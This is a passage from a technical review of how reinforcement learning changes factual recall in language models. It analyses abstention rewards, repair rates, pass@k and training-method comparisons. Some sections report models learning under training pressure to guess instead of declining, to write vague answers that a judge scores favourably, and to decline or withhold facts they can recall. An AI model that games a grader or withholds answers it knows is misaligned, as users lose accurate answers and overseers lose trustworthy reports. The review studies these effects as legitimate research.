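which is positive only if *q* exceeds *t*. A target of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1 point and a target of 0.9 to a penalty of 9.

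Reinforcement learning with a 1-or-0 reward creates the same incentive. If one response in a group is correct, two are wrong and two decline to answer, the correct one gets an advantage of +2 and each of the others gets −0.5. Declining can never get a positive advantage under this reward, so training tends to eliminate it.

### Declined questions in two experiments

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this with reasoning off. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions, with a 64-token limit on responses and a prompt that allowed the models to decline to answer. With a 1-or-0 reward, the models stopped declining altogether. The BioASQ questions in the table are biomedical.

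| Model and test | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Correct, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions | 38.7% → 56.3% | 6.0% → 0% | 55.3% → 43.7% | 41% → 56% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 71.6% → 76.8% | 1.3% → 0% | 27.1% → 23.2% | 73% → 77% |
| Llama, BioASQ | 55.8% → 66.0% | 0.3% → 0% | 43.9% → 34.0% | 56% → 66% |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 23.0% → 37.0% | 32.5% → 0% | 44.5% → 63.0% | 34% → 37% |
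| Qwen, TriviaQA | 49.7% → 64.2% | 17.0% → 0% | 33.3% → 35.8% | 60% → 64% |
| Qwen, BioASQ | 43.2% → 60.7% | 21.8% → 0% | 35.0% → 39.3% | 55% → 61% |

Guessing on questions it used to decline cannot explain most of Llama's gain. Before training, it declined only 6% of Natural Questions, so even if it later guessed right on all of these, more than 11 of the 17.6 points gained must come from questions it had answered incorrectly. On BioASQ, it declined almost no questions before training and still gained 10 points.

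For Qwen, guessing may explain much more of the gain. If the questions it declined were as easy for it as the ones it attempted, answering them would have added about 11 of its 14 points on Natural Questions. The remaining 3 points are the rise in its accuracy on attempted questions. But a model that declines sensibly mostly declines hard questions, so guessing probably added less than 11 points and better recall added more than 3.

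The gains on Natural Questions are close to those Yang and colleagues found for the same two models (16 points for Llama and 13 for Qwen), although the two studies used different judges. Yang and colleagues did not give their models an option to decline, which leaves less room for a shift towards guessing. The models may still have declined sometimes, but neither Yang and colleagues nor Ma and Hewitt report how often theirs did.

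Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, obtained results that look much more like guessing. They trained the same two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages, and tested them with and without retrieved documents. One reward distinguished only between correct answers and everything else. The other had three levels: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. These are the closed-book results on CRAG:

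| Model | Training | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Correct, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 40.1% | 15.4% | 44.5% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Two-level reward | 42.8% | 0% | 57.2% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Three-level reward | 38.7% | 45.0% | 16.3% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 30.6% | 21.3% | 48.1% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Two-level reward | 35.3% | 0.2% | 64.5% | 35% |
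| Qwen2.5-7B | Three-level reward | 24.9% | 66.4% | 8.7% | 74% |

With the two-level reward, both models answered more questions correctly, but their accuracy on attempted questions fell. Extra guessing could explain the whole gain.

Wei and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning in every condition, so they do not compare results with and without it. Their results could differ from those of Gao and colleagues because training adds less when a model already reasons, but the two studies also used different training questions, prompts and tests.

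### Rewards for declining

After training with the three-level reward, Llama made about a third as many errors on CRAG as before, and its share of correct answers fell by only 1.4 points. Fewer false statements are useful, but they aren't evidence of better recall.

In the earlier group with one correct answer, two wrong ones and two that decline, the three-level reward gives the correct answer an advantage of +1.60, each wrong one −1.07 and each declined one +0.27. Declining now scores above average because wrong answers outnumber correct ones. *TIAR* (2026) shows that this reward fixes the threshold at one half, so declining gets a higher average reward than answering whenever fewer than half of the attempts at a question are correct. Training therefore pushes the model to decline a question it would answer correctly 40% of the time, so its overall accuracy can understate its recall.

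Training can also make a model decline too often. Early on, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals, and in those groups refusals always get the higher advantage. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen declined 83% of Natural Questions after training with the three-level reward, and that Llama declined every question when trained with small batches. Once every rollout is a refusal, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of this collapse and presents it as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues.

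When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a rule-based check, the model gave no correct answers on CRAG and declined about 96% of questions. A strict check may penalize correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, which would make declining safer than answering.

Gao and colleagues avoided the collapse by making the reward depend on all eight rollouts for a question. If any rollout is correct, wrong answers and refusals both get −1. If none is correct, refusals get +1. For the first half of training, half the questions use the ordinary 1-or-0 reward, so that the model improves its recall before it learns to refuse. After training, the share of Natural Questions that Llama answered correctly rose from 38.7% to 42.7%, and the share it answered wrongly fell from 55.3% to 16.7%.

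The opposite failure occurs when a model never declines to answer, because training then has no refusals to reinforce. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem on open-ended questions. Gao and colleagues also found it when the first half of training used only the 1-or-0 reward.

A more flexible approach is to put the required confidence in the prompt. An earlier attempt at this failed. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with one refusal and four wrong answers, the refusal's advantage is +2 and each wrong answer's is −0.5 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 9, so the model cannot learn from the size of the penalty. The researchers removed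 the division and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on.

As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model went from declining about 19% of questions to declining about 49%. Its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. These figures are averages over eight benchmarks, some of them in mathematics and science. They imply that the share of all questions answered correctly fell from roughly 55% to 41%. The model's weights stayed the same, so a change in willingness to answer can move accuracy over all questions by about 14 points without changing what the model has stored.

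### What to report besides accuracy

A study of factual training should report the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers before and after training, along with accuracy on attempted questions, because any one of these figures can mislead on its own. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), training that gave full reward for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on attempted PopQA questions from 22.3% to 40.2%. But the trained model declined 55.2% of the questions, and its overall accuracy fell slightly.

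The same study also tested its models on short questions with a prompt that required an answer. Running such a test before and after training is the most direct way to remove the effect of declining to answer, since both versions must guess when unsure.

Graders need a clear rule for responses that fall between an answer and a refusal. Gao and colleagues noticed that when a language model judge sorted responses into correct, wrong and declined, training encouraged vague responses that could count as correct if they happened to include the answer and as declined if they did not. They therefore used software to filter out responses with phrases such as "I don't know" first, and sent only the rest to the judge.

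## Where the trained gain comes from

Wording, grading and guessing probably don't explain all of the accuracy that models gain from reinforcement learning. The rest could come from new facts or from better recall of stored ones. In the answer-only experiments by Yang and colleagues, training had little opportunity to supply the facts in the test, because the reward never reveals a correct answer and no test question asks for the same fact as a training question. Their further analyses measure how close the models were, before training, to the answers they gave afterward.

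### Failed questions that training repaired

Before training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question and counted the correct ones. They then took the questions that the model had missed under greedy decoding and measured how many the trained model got right, a share they call the repair rate. These are the rates for Natural Questions:

| Correct answers among 128 samples before training | Repair rate |
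|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

The pattern on TriviaQA was similar. Training was most likely to correct the model on questions whose right answer it already produced fairly often. When the right answer had 9 to 16 hits, a probability of roughly 10%, training made it the model's greedy answer in about half of cases, even though the model had not trained on those questions.

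The last row is unexpected because a model that answers a question correctly more than half the time would normally also answer it correctly under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding can still produce a wrong answer if the correct answers are split among several phrasings, so that a wrong answer has the most likely first word. The judge may also have rejected a correct greedy answer because of its wording, as it did with 11 of the 56 correct answers in the human check before training. Repairs in this group may therefore come more from changes in wording than from better recall.

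Even guessing among equally likely answers cannot explain the first row. A repair rate of 6% would require guessing among about 17 answers. But if the untrained model had chosen evenly among 17 answers, 128 samples would have missed the right one only about once in 2,300 cases, so such a question would almost never have been in this group. A harder explanation to rule out is that the model learned during training which answers tend to be correct.

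Repair rates also count only gains. Any change to a model's weights will alter its answers to some questions on which two candidates are nearly tied, and some of those changes will be improvements. The net gains of 13 to 16 points on Natural Questions show that training did more than change answers at random. Yang and colleagues report repair rates only for reinforcement learning. Rates for the models trained with SFT or RFT would help show which part of the pattern is specific to it.

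### What happens with many samples

Yang and colleagues also compared pass@k before and after training, using up to 256 samples per question. With one or two samples, the trained models often did as well as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32. The trained models stayed ahead up to *k* = 64, but the gap narrowed substantially as *k* approached 256. These results held on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA.

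This is expected if training makes existing answers more likely. For example, if training raises the chance of a correct answer in one sample from 2% to 40%, the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 samples rises only from 99.4% to almost 100%. If training had added many new facts, the untrained model should still have scored well below the trained one with 256 samples.

Lucky guesses weaken this argument, because they also raise pass@k at large *k*. The comparison would be more informative if it covered only questions with many possible answers.

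The effect of reasoning looked different in tests by Gekhman and colleagues. When they switched reasoning on without further training, the gap in pass@k between reasoning on and off often grew with *k*. Reinforcement learning without reasoning may mainly make a model more likely to give answers it can already sample directly, while reasoning may also help it produce answers it almost never gives directly. This is only a hypothesis, because the two studies used different models and questions, and Gekhman and colleagues stopped at 100 samples. Pass@k curves for all four combinations of training and reasoning would test it.

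### Learning from answers that almost never appear

To find out which training questions produce the gain, Yang and colleagues sorted them by the number of correct answers among 128 samples from the untrained model. They trained separate models on equally large sets from three of the groups and measured how much of the full gain each recovered:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{accuracy after subset training}-\text{accuracy before training}}{\text{accuracy after full training}-\text{accuracy before training}}$$

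The analysis excludes questions with one or two correct answers, which are hard to distinguish from questions with none. The results are averages over three models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

| Training questions, by correct answers among 128 samples | Share of the full gain recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 3–64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |
| 0 and 3–64 combined | 100% |

Questions with no correct answers make up only about 18% of the training data, or roughly 1,800 of 10,000 questions, yet they recovered most of the gain. (The combined set may have done better partly because it was larger. Yang and colleagues matched the combined sets in size with each other but not with the single groups.)

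The result is surprising because reinforcement learning needs correct answers to reinforce, and a correct answer with a probability of 0.5% per sample is missing from a set of 128 samples 53% of the time.

Training makes eight passes with five rollouts each, which gives the model another 40 tries. The chance of at least one correct answer in those tries is

$$1-0.995^{40}\approx 18\%$$

If all 1,800 questions were like this, about 330 would produce at least one correct rollout. A lone correct answer in a group of five gets an advantage of +2, so training reinforces it strongly. The estimate of 330 assumes the probability of a correct rollout stays fixed, but it could rise as the model learns from other questions. The average reward on these questions started near zero and rose steadily, though some of that rise must come from the model memorizing answers it had found earlier.

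A few successes can also teach a model something general. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied this with small models trained from scratch on text puzzles. Each puzzle has a default tool that usually works, but if that tool keeps failing, the best move is to switch to another. Before reinforcement learning, some of the models almost never switched.

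Across 400 runs, the best predictor of whether a model learned to switch was the expected number of rollout groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. Models learned to switch in one in ten runs with about 10 such groups, half of runs with 35, and nine in ten runs with 80. In most runs, the model learned to switch for all nine rules in the puzzles or for none. In one run, the model never tried switching for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

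The threshold of 35 depends on the training recipe, so it does not carry over to factual questions, but the same count can be estimated for them. With 1,800 questions, eight passes and a 0.5% chance that a sampled answer is correct, about 360 groups would contain a correct answer. With a 0.01% chance, only about seven would. Many SimpleQA questions may be closer to the second case, which would help to explain why training on 2,000 of them brought no clear gain.

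### Learned guesses

A model could also improve by learning which answers are common. *Inside-Out* (2025) treats a question as easy to guess if it has few possible answers and the same answer applies to many subjects. There are only about 200 capital cities, for instance, but billions of possible spouses. Gekhman and colleagues likewise class people's names as hard to guess and professions as easy. Yang and colleagues filter out facts that appear in both training and test questions, but the two sets can still share answers, so a model could learn in training that "actor" is often right.

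Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also teaches a model which answers are common, so its gains give a rough measure of the effect of learned guessing. On PopQA, SFT gained an average of 5.3 points and reinforcement learning 6.5. PopQA's questions follow templates, and some ask for a genre, an occupation or a sport, so learned guessing could account for much of the gain there. On Natural Questions, SFT gained only 1.4 points, compared with 14.4 for reinforcement learning, so learned guessing is a much less likely explanation.

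### Training on rare facts and testing on common ones

In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) reduced the scope for learned guesses by training and testing on different kinds of fact. They counted how often the subject and answer of each PopQA question appear within 100 tokens of each other in Dolma, a public collection of pre-training text. The training set had 731 facts with a count of zero, and the test set had 208 facts with a count above 100. Qwen3-8B had missed all of these questions in three separate runs.

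The training questions asked for directors, screenwriters, genres, producers and authors. Almost half of the test questions asked for composers, and the rest asked for things such as fathers, capitals and birthplaces. The two sets share no relations, so learning the most common film genres would not help on the test.

After GRPO with 16 rollouts per question, accuracy on the test set rose from 0% to 10.1%, or 21 of 208 questions (95% confidence interval 6.7% to 14.9%). SFT on the same training questions reached 0.96%, or two questions. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, GRPO reached 7.05% and SFT 0.64%.

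The starting score is 0% because Zhang and colleagues selected questions that the model had missed three times in a row. A model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time still has a 34% chance of doing this, so the test set will include some questions that the model may get right on a fourth try without any training. The SFT model answered two of the same questions correctly, which suggests that few correct answers are due to chance.

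SFT might have hidden some of these recoveries by damaging the model's recall. After RFT on a fixed set of its own correct answers, which is probably less disruptive, the model got five questions right. Even if all five were due to chance, GRPO would still have recovered 16 more. Retesting the untrained model would measure chance recovery directly.

Ordinary guessing is also unlikely to explain the whole gain. Only 25 of the test questions ask for an occupation, religion, sport or country, and for guessing to explain it all, the model would have had to guess 21 of those correctly. Breaking down the 21 correct answers by relation would show how much guessing contributed.

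If the training facts were missing from Qwen3's pre-training text, the model must have guessed every rewarded answer. Some of those facts were probably present, though, because Qwen3 was not trained on Dolma. In either case, the training questions could not have taught the model who composed a piece of music in the test set. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve access to stored facts.

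It is less clear whether the model reasoned. Qwen3-8B can answer with reasoning on or off, and Zhang and colleagues do not say which mode or prompt they used in this training. They call the starting model "Instruct", their label for versions that do not reason by default, but they allowed responses of up to 10,000 tokens, which leaves room for reasoning. The reward was 1 if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in the response, so a model could earn it by first writing out related facts or by listing several candidates.

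If the model answered directly both before and after training, the 10.1-point gain measures the effect of training without reasoning. If it wrote out related facts before answering, better reasoning could explain the gain. The comparison with SFT would then also be confounded, because SFT trained the model to give only the answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning teaches a model to move step by step through related knowledge, but this experiment does not test that explanation. Comparing response lengths before and after training would help show whether it applies here.

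### An experiment with almost no gain in recall

In a more recent experiment, reinforcement learning barely changed recall. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to answer closed-book questions in a few words or to reply "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. In one test, they blocked the words "I don't know", which forced the models to give their best answer to every question. The accuracy of the models trained with an answer key was then within half a point of the untrained models' accuracy. (This leaves out a few runs in which the model had learned to decline almost every question.)

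Yang and colleagues trained the same two models without reasoning and found gains of 5 to 16 points on the same three question sets. Several differences could explain the contrast:

- Yue and Vance set the KL coefficient at 0.2, which is 200 times the value used by Yang and colleagues. At 0.2, an answer whose probability grows a thousandfold incurs a penalty of about 1.4, which exceeds the reward for being correct.
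- They trained on 750 questions and about 31,000 rollouts, instead of up to 10,000 questions and 400,000 rollouts.
- Their reward for "I don't know" gives a model an alternative to trying unlikely answers.

The KL penalty made a difference. Without it, between 22% and 94% of the models' answers to new questions changed, but accuracy did not always improve. In two Llama runs with a lenient judge, it fell by half. Repeating Yang and colleagues' training with a KL coefficient of 0.2 would show how much of their gain depends on a weak penalty.

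Yue and Vance also found that the form of an answer carries over to new questions. When they used an OLMo model as the judge, Llama's answers to Natural Questions became full sentences and doubled in length, and Llama correctly answered about a third of the questions it had previously missed. Writing a sentence may help recall by giving the model more context before the answer. Yang and colleagues saw their largest gains on Natural Questions, so it matters whether answers grew longer in their experiments too.

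Training can affect a whole category of questions as well. Yue and Vance changed the grader's verdicts on 12 of the 750 training questions, all about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. Llama later declined 5% of similar questions it could answer before training if the grader had accepted its correct answers to those 12, and 90% if the grader had rejected them. Reinforcement learning had made the model withhold facts it could still recall. In a related experiment with a strict judge, it still gave the right capital about 95% of the time once "I don't know" was blocked.

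These results suggest that a model could also improve on new questions by learning what works for each type of question, without getting better at recall in general. The filter used by Yang and colleagues would not prevent this, because training and test questions can still ask for the same relation. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is more convincing on this point because its training and test sets share no relations.

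### Fresh answers and wrong answers

GRPO differs from simpler methods mainly in that it samples new answers as the model changes and makes wrong answers less likely. Yang and colleagues compared it with three alternatives on the same training questions. The table gives gains in percentage points, averaged over their three models. On SimpleQA, none of the methods produced a meaningful gain.

| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
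|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference answers | 1.3 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| RFT, with new answers each round | 3.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| GRPO | 9.3 | 14.4 | 6.5 |

They conclude that both differences matter. RFT, which learns only from the correct new answers, gained 4.3 points on average, compared with 10.1 for GRPO. GRPO's advantage was much smaller on PopQA. For Qwen, GRPO scored 22.27% and SFT 22.07%, a difference of about 17 questions out of 8,689.

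Zhang and colleagues separated the two differences more directly by changing how often each method sampled new answers. They used Qwen3-8B and the 208 test questions described above.

| Method | When the model samples answers for training | Learns from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Never | No | 0.96% |
| RFT | Once, before training | No | 2.40% |
| RFT | For every batch | No | 9.62% |
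| GRPO | Once, before training | Yes | 3.37% |
| GRPO | Once per pass | Yes | 7.69% |
| GRPO | Before every update | Yes | 10.1% |

Sampling fresh answers for every batch added 7.2 points to RFT, with a 95% interval of 3.4 to 11.5, and sampling them before every update added 6.7 points to GRPO. Ma and Hewitt's results with reasoning are consistent with this. On TriviaQA, fine-tuning on a fixed set of correct traces gave only 37% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

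Learning from wrong answers seemed to add very little. With fresh answers, GRPO got one more question right than RFT. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.9 to 4.8 points, so learning from wrong answers could still account for almost half of GRPO's gain.

The two studies therefore disagree about RFT, which achieved 95% of GRPO's gain in Zhang and colleagues' tests but only 43% in Yang and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues sampled new answers for RFT only once per pass through the questions, for up to 15 passes. When Zhang and colleagues sampled once per pass in GRPO, instead of before every update, the gain fell to 76% of its full size. A similar loss would explain less than half of RFT's shortfall, and even that is uncertain because the difference between the two GRPO runs could be due to chance.

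The mix of easy and hard questions may explain more. In each round of RFT, Yang and colleagues sampled five answers per question and kept one correct answer if there was any. If a model gets one question right 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, the easy question supplies a training example in practically every round, but the hard one does so in only 5% of rounds. GRPO learns only from groups that contain both correct and wrong answers, and each of these two questions produces such a group 5% of the time. RFT therefore includes the easy question about 20 times as often as the hard one, while GRPO learns from both equally often. (The imbalance in actual learning is smaller, since training on an answer that is already almost certain changes the weights very little.)

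In the study of training subsets, training on easy questions recovered only 31% of the full gain. Zhang and colleagues trained only on questions that the model had missed three times, so easy questions could not dominate their RFT data. That may be why RFT did so well in their experiment.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested similar explanations on a counting task that requires reasoning. GRPO beat RFT by 10.9 points, even though Chaudhry tried nine settings for each version of RFT and only one for GRPO. Three rounds of RFT with new samples closed about 30% of that gap. Hard prompts made up a third of one training set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct samples that RFT used. But limiting RFT to prompts the model got right only some of the time did not help, so the mix of questions may not be the whole explanation. Counting problems also differ from factual questions because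 a model can work out the answer to a counting problem.

Other work on reasoning suggests that training does not always need wrong answers. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that repeated training on correct samples alone matched or outperformed PPO and iterative DPO. But Chaudhry cites work by Zhu, Xia and colleagues in which training only by penalizing wrong answers often matched GRPO.

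Yang and colleagues may also have used a weak version of RFT. On Natural Questions, Llama's accuracy under RFT peaked early and then collapsed, which could mean that the training settings were unsuitable. To test whether learning from wrong answers matters for factual recall, an experimenter could rerun RFT on the same questions, sample new answers for every batch and skip any group in which all the answers are correct. If RFT still fell well short of GRPO, the most likely reason would be that GRPO also learns from wrong answers.

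### Why DPO did so little

DPO also learns from wrong answers, yet it gained only about one point on average in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Tian and colleagues had obtained large improvements with it on biographies. One important difference is that Tian and colleagues sampled both the preferred and the rejected answer from a model, while Yang and colleagues used the reference answer as the preferred one and the most common wrong answer among 16 samples as the rejected one.

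If the model almost never gives the reference answer, or would word it differently, DPO can reduce its loss without making that answer more likely. Suppose a wrong answer falls from a probability of 30% to 3% while the reference answer stays at 0.1%. The log-probability margin between them shifts by log 10, or about 2.3, in the reference answer's favor, which lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.585 when β = 0.1. But the 27 percentage points taken from the wrong answer have gone to other answers, and the model's new greedy answer is probably wrong too.

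Lin and colleagues found a more harmful version of this problem with biographies. Accuracy fell sharply when the preferred answers came from a model that could look facts up.

The tasks also differ. Some of the gains that Tian and colleagues found may have come from the model leaving out doubtful claims, which a model that must name a single entity cannot do. Yang and colleagues also used the same pairs throughout training, so once the model had stopped giving one wrong answer, no pair discouraged the next one.

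An experimenter could separate these explanations by using DPO to train the model on pairs of its own correct and wrong answers, first with a fixed set and then with new pairs sampled after each pass. An improvement with the fixed set would suggest that the source of the preferred answers matters, and a further improvement with new pairs would show that fresh samples help.

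## Comparisons of released models

Many claims about reasoning and factual accuracy come from comparisons of released models. Researchers give the same questions to a reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, and an ordinary model from the same family, such as DeepSeek-V3. This requires no training, so they can include even the largest models.

Comparing released models is also the weakest way to separate training from reasoning. The two models may differ in training text and training stages, as well as in whether they reason before answering. In the four-score design, this resembles comparing *A* with *D*, with *B* and *C* missing and other differences mixed in. Developers rarely publish their full training methods, so researchers cannot correct for those differences.

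### Eight pairs

Besides running controlled training, Zhang and colleagues compared eight pairs of ordinary and reasoning models. The questions included 5,000 from PopQA and a multiple-choice set, MedConceptsQA, on the meaning of medical codes. Each model answered each question three times, and they scored its most common answer.

One prompt asked for only the final answer. A "structured" prompt told the model to recall related information first. For PopQA, the model had to identify the type of fact and recall what was relevant. For a medical code, it had to recall the code's category and then consider each option. The table gives percent accuracy for the ordinary model, then the reasoning model.

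| Model family | PopQA, direct | PopQA, structured | Medical codes, direct | Medical codes, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.2 / 38.6 | 31.0 / 37.5 | 37.9 / 48.2 | 46.9 / 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.5 / 23.7 | 26.2 / 26.2 | 33.8 / 40.0 | 40.6 / 42.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 23.1 / 28.8 | 30.2 / 31.2 | 39.8 / 49.8 | 48.9 / 47.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 42.9 / 49.4 | 54.1 / 56.7 | 54.2 / 64.1 | 63.1 / 58.0 |
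| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 43.0 / 51.3 | 56.9 / 56.9 | 54.1 / 77.8 | 71.7 / 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 56.5 / 56.7 | 52.6 / 79.4 | 78.5 / 77.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 50.7 / 58.0 | 56.6 / 65.2 | 59.5 / 83.4 | 75.0 / 83.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 50.7 / 59.7 | 64.9 / 68.2 | 69.9 / 90.5 | 87.5 / 91.1 |

With the direct prompt, the reasoning models led by an average of 7 points on PopQA and 16 on medical codes. The structured prompt reduced these gaps to 3 and 2 points. The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 on medical codes fell from 23.7 points to 7.5, but Kimi-K2's gap on PopQA grew slightly. A third test, on patent codes, showed a similar overall pattern, but it had only 94 questions, so a single answer changes a model's score by more than a point.

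With the direct prompt, the reasoning models still wrote a reasoning trace and kept only the final answer short. The gap between them and the ordinary model under this prompt therefore includes the benefit of reasoning during the test. The structured prompt lets the ordinary model write something useful before it answers too. Most of the gap seems to come from writing before answering, not from extra facts in the reasoning models' weights.

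Some of the pairs are closer to a test of reasoning alone. Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.5 are hybrid models, so each pair probably compares the same weights with reasoning off and on. DeepSeek-V3.1 has the largest gap on medical codes, 26.8 points, so a large gap does not require different weights.

Zhang and colleagues state that these comparisons are observational and do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

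### What the structured prompt adds

In one example, when asked what procedure code 57.95 means, DeepSeek-V3 chose a treatment for pressure in the eye. With the structured prompt, it first recalled that category 57 covers bladder operations, then correctly chose the replacement of a urinary catheter. DeepSeek-R1 followed similar steps without being instructed to.

But the other options concerned the eye, a joint and the heart, so the model could have eliminated them using the code's category alone, without having stored its exact description. PopQA avoids this problem because its questions have no options.

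On PopQA, however, part of the benefit may come from the wording of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also tried a "chain-of-thought" prompt, but its template puts the explanation after the answer, too late to improve it. This prompt still raised the ordinary models' accuracy on PopQA by an average of 5.5 points, compared with 9.7 for the structured prompt. Grading was by exact match, so some of the gain may have come from answers that were closer to the reference wording. On medical codes, the answer-first prompt raised accuracy by only 4.3 points and the structured prompt by 13.8, which is better evidence that recalling the hierarchy helped.

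The structured prompt also lowered some reasoning models' scores. For Qwen3-235B-A22B on medical codes, the gap moved 15 points in the ordinary model's favour, but 6 of those points came from a drop in the reasoning model's score.

### Short and long paths through a hierarchy

If reasoning models are better at moving through stored knowledge, their advantage should grow when a question requires more steps. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 for the nearest common ancestor of two items in a hierarchy.

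In the DBpedia ontology, a classification of concepts drawn from Wikipedia, one path runs from psychologist to person to animal to eukaryote, and another from cultivated variety to plant to eukaryote. The nearest common ancestor is eukaryote, and the question has a depth of five, the total steps on both paths. A score from 0 to 1 measured whether the model listed the right ancestors in the right order.

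On patent codes, the ordinary model scored 0.865 at depth two and the reasoning model scored 0.725. The reasoning model was ahead from depth four onward and led by 0.107 at depth six. On DBpedia, the ordinary model led by 0.083 at depth two, and the reasoning model led by 0.054 at depth six.

The patent test has only 20 questions per depth. If the standard deviation of scores across questions is about 0.3 (an assumed figure), a difference of 0.107 is close to one standard error and could easily be due to chance. The DBpedia test has 100 questions per depth and shows a similar reversal, which makes the pattern more credible. But both tests use the same two models, which differ in more than reinforcement learning.

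The result also does not explain the gains on PopQA, because most PopQA questions ask for a single relation, such as a person's occupation, and the ordinary model did better on the shortest paths.

### Questions change more than statements

Zhang and colleagues also compared the internal activity of the pre-trained model Qwen2.5-32B with that of its later versions. They gave each model 100 questions about medical codes and, separately, 100 statements containing the answers. For each text, they recorded the activity at the last token in every layer as a list of numbers (a vector). They then used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, to measure how closely each later version matched the pre-trained model.

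| Version | Similarity on questions | Similarity on statements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.966 | 0.976 |
| Reasoning | 0.950 | 0.961 |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.808 | 0.892 |

Questions changed more than statements in every version. Zhang and colleagues conclude that later training mainly changes how a model processes a question and leaves its stored facts largely intact.

The ordinary version shows almost the same difference as the reasoning version, so the pattern is not specific to training for reasoning. It may arise simply because models prepare a response at the end of a question, and all post-training changes how they respond. Similar activity on a statement does not prove that the model can still recall the fact without seeing the statement.

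### Reasoning models that score lower

Other comparisons have found that reasoning models are less accurate. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, sorted twelve reasoning models by whether their developers had used supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, reinforcement learning, or both in that order. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a non-reasoning counterpart.

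| Training for reasoning | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

The contrast between the groups suggests that a model needs both stages, but some of it could come from differences in their baselines. In the first group, three of the four baselines had already learned to follow instructions, and one of these was Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned off. In the other two groups, Yao and colleagues compared the reasoning models with what they label base models, which received three worked examples.

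The models trained only by reinforcement learning were also rewarded mostly for mathematics and similar tasks with checkable answers, so their losses in factual accuracy don't show what happens when a developer rewards correct answers to factual questions, as was done in the experiments by Ma and Hewitt and by Yang and colleagues.

DeepMath-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, lost some accuracy because it sometimes repeated the same thought until it reached its output limit, or gave a final answer that contradicted its reasoning trace. On TriviaQA, a judge model found repetition in 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers and a contradiction in 4.3%. DeepMath-Zero answered 65.6% of questions wrongly, so fixing all these cases could recover at most about 12 of the 20 percentage points of accuracy it had lost.

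Yao and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning alone and fine-tuning alone each made models less calibrated. They trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer correctly, and concluded that these models had partly lost information about their own uncertainty. That conclusion is doubtful because nine of the ten reported classifier accuracies are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, which suggests an error in the table. They acknowledge that they only analysed released models and call for experiments with stricter controls.

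Distillation, which fine-tunes a model on another model's reasoning traces, also did poorly in some of Zhang and colleagues' tests. With direct prompts on medical codes, a Qwen2.5-32B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.5%, about the same as the ordinary version (37.9%) and well below the reasoning version (48.2%). It did beat the ordinary version on PopQA. Zhang and colleagues examined 40 of the distilled model's wrong answers, and in 32 of them the model wrote phrases such as "wait" but never really abandoned its first guess. A model can evidently copy the style of a reasoning trace without learning to use reasoning for recall.

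### More correct answers and more false ones

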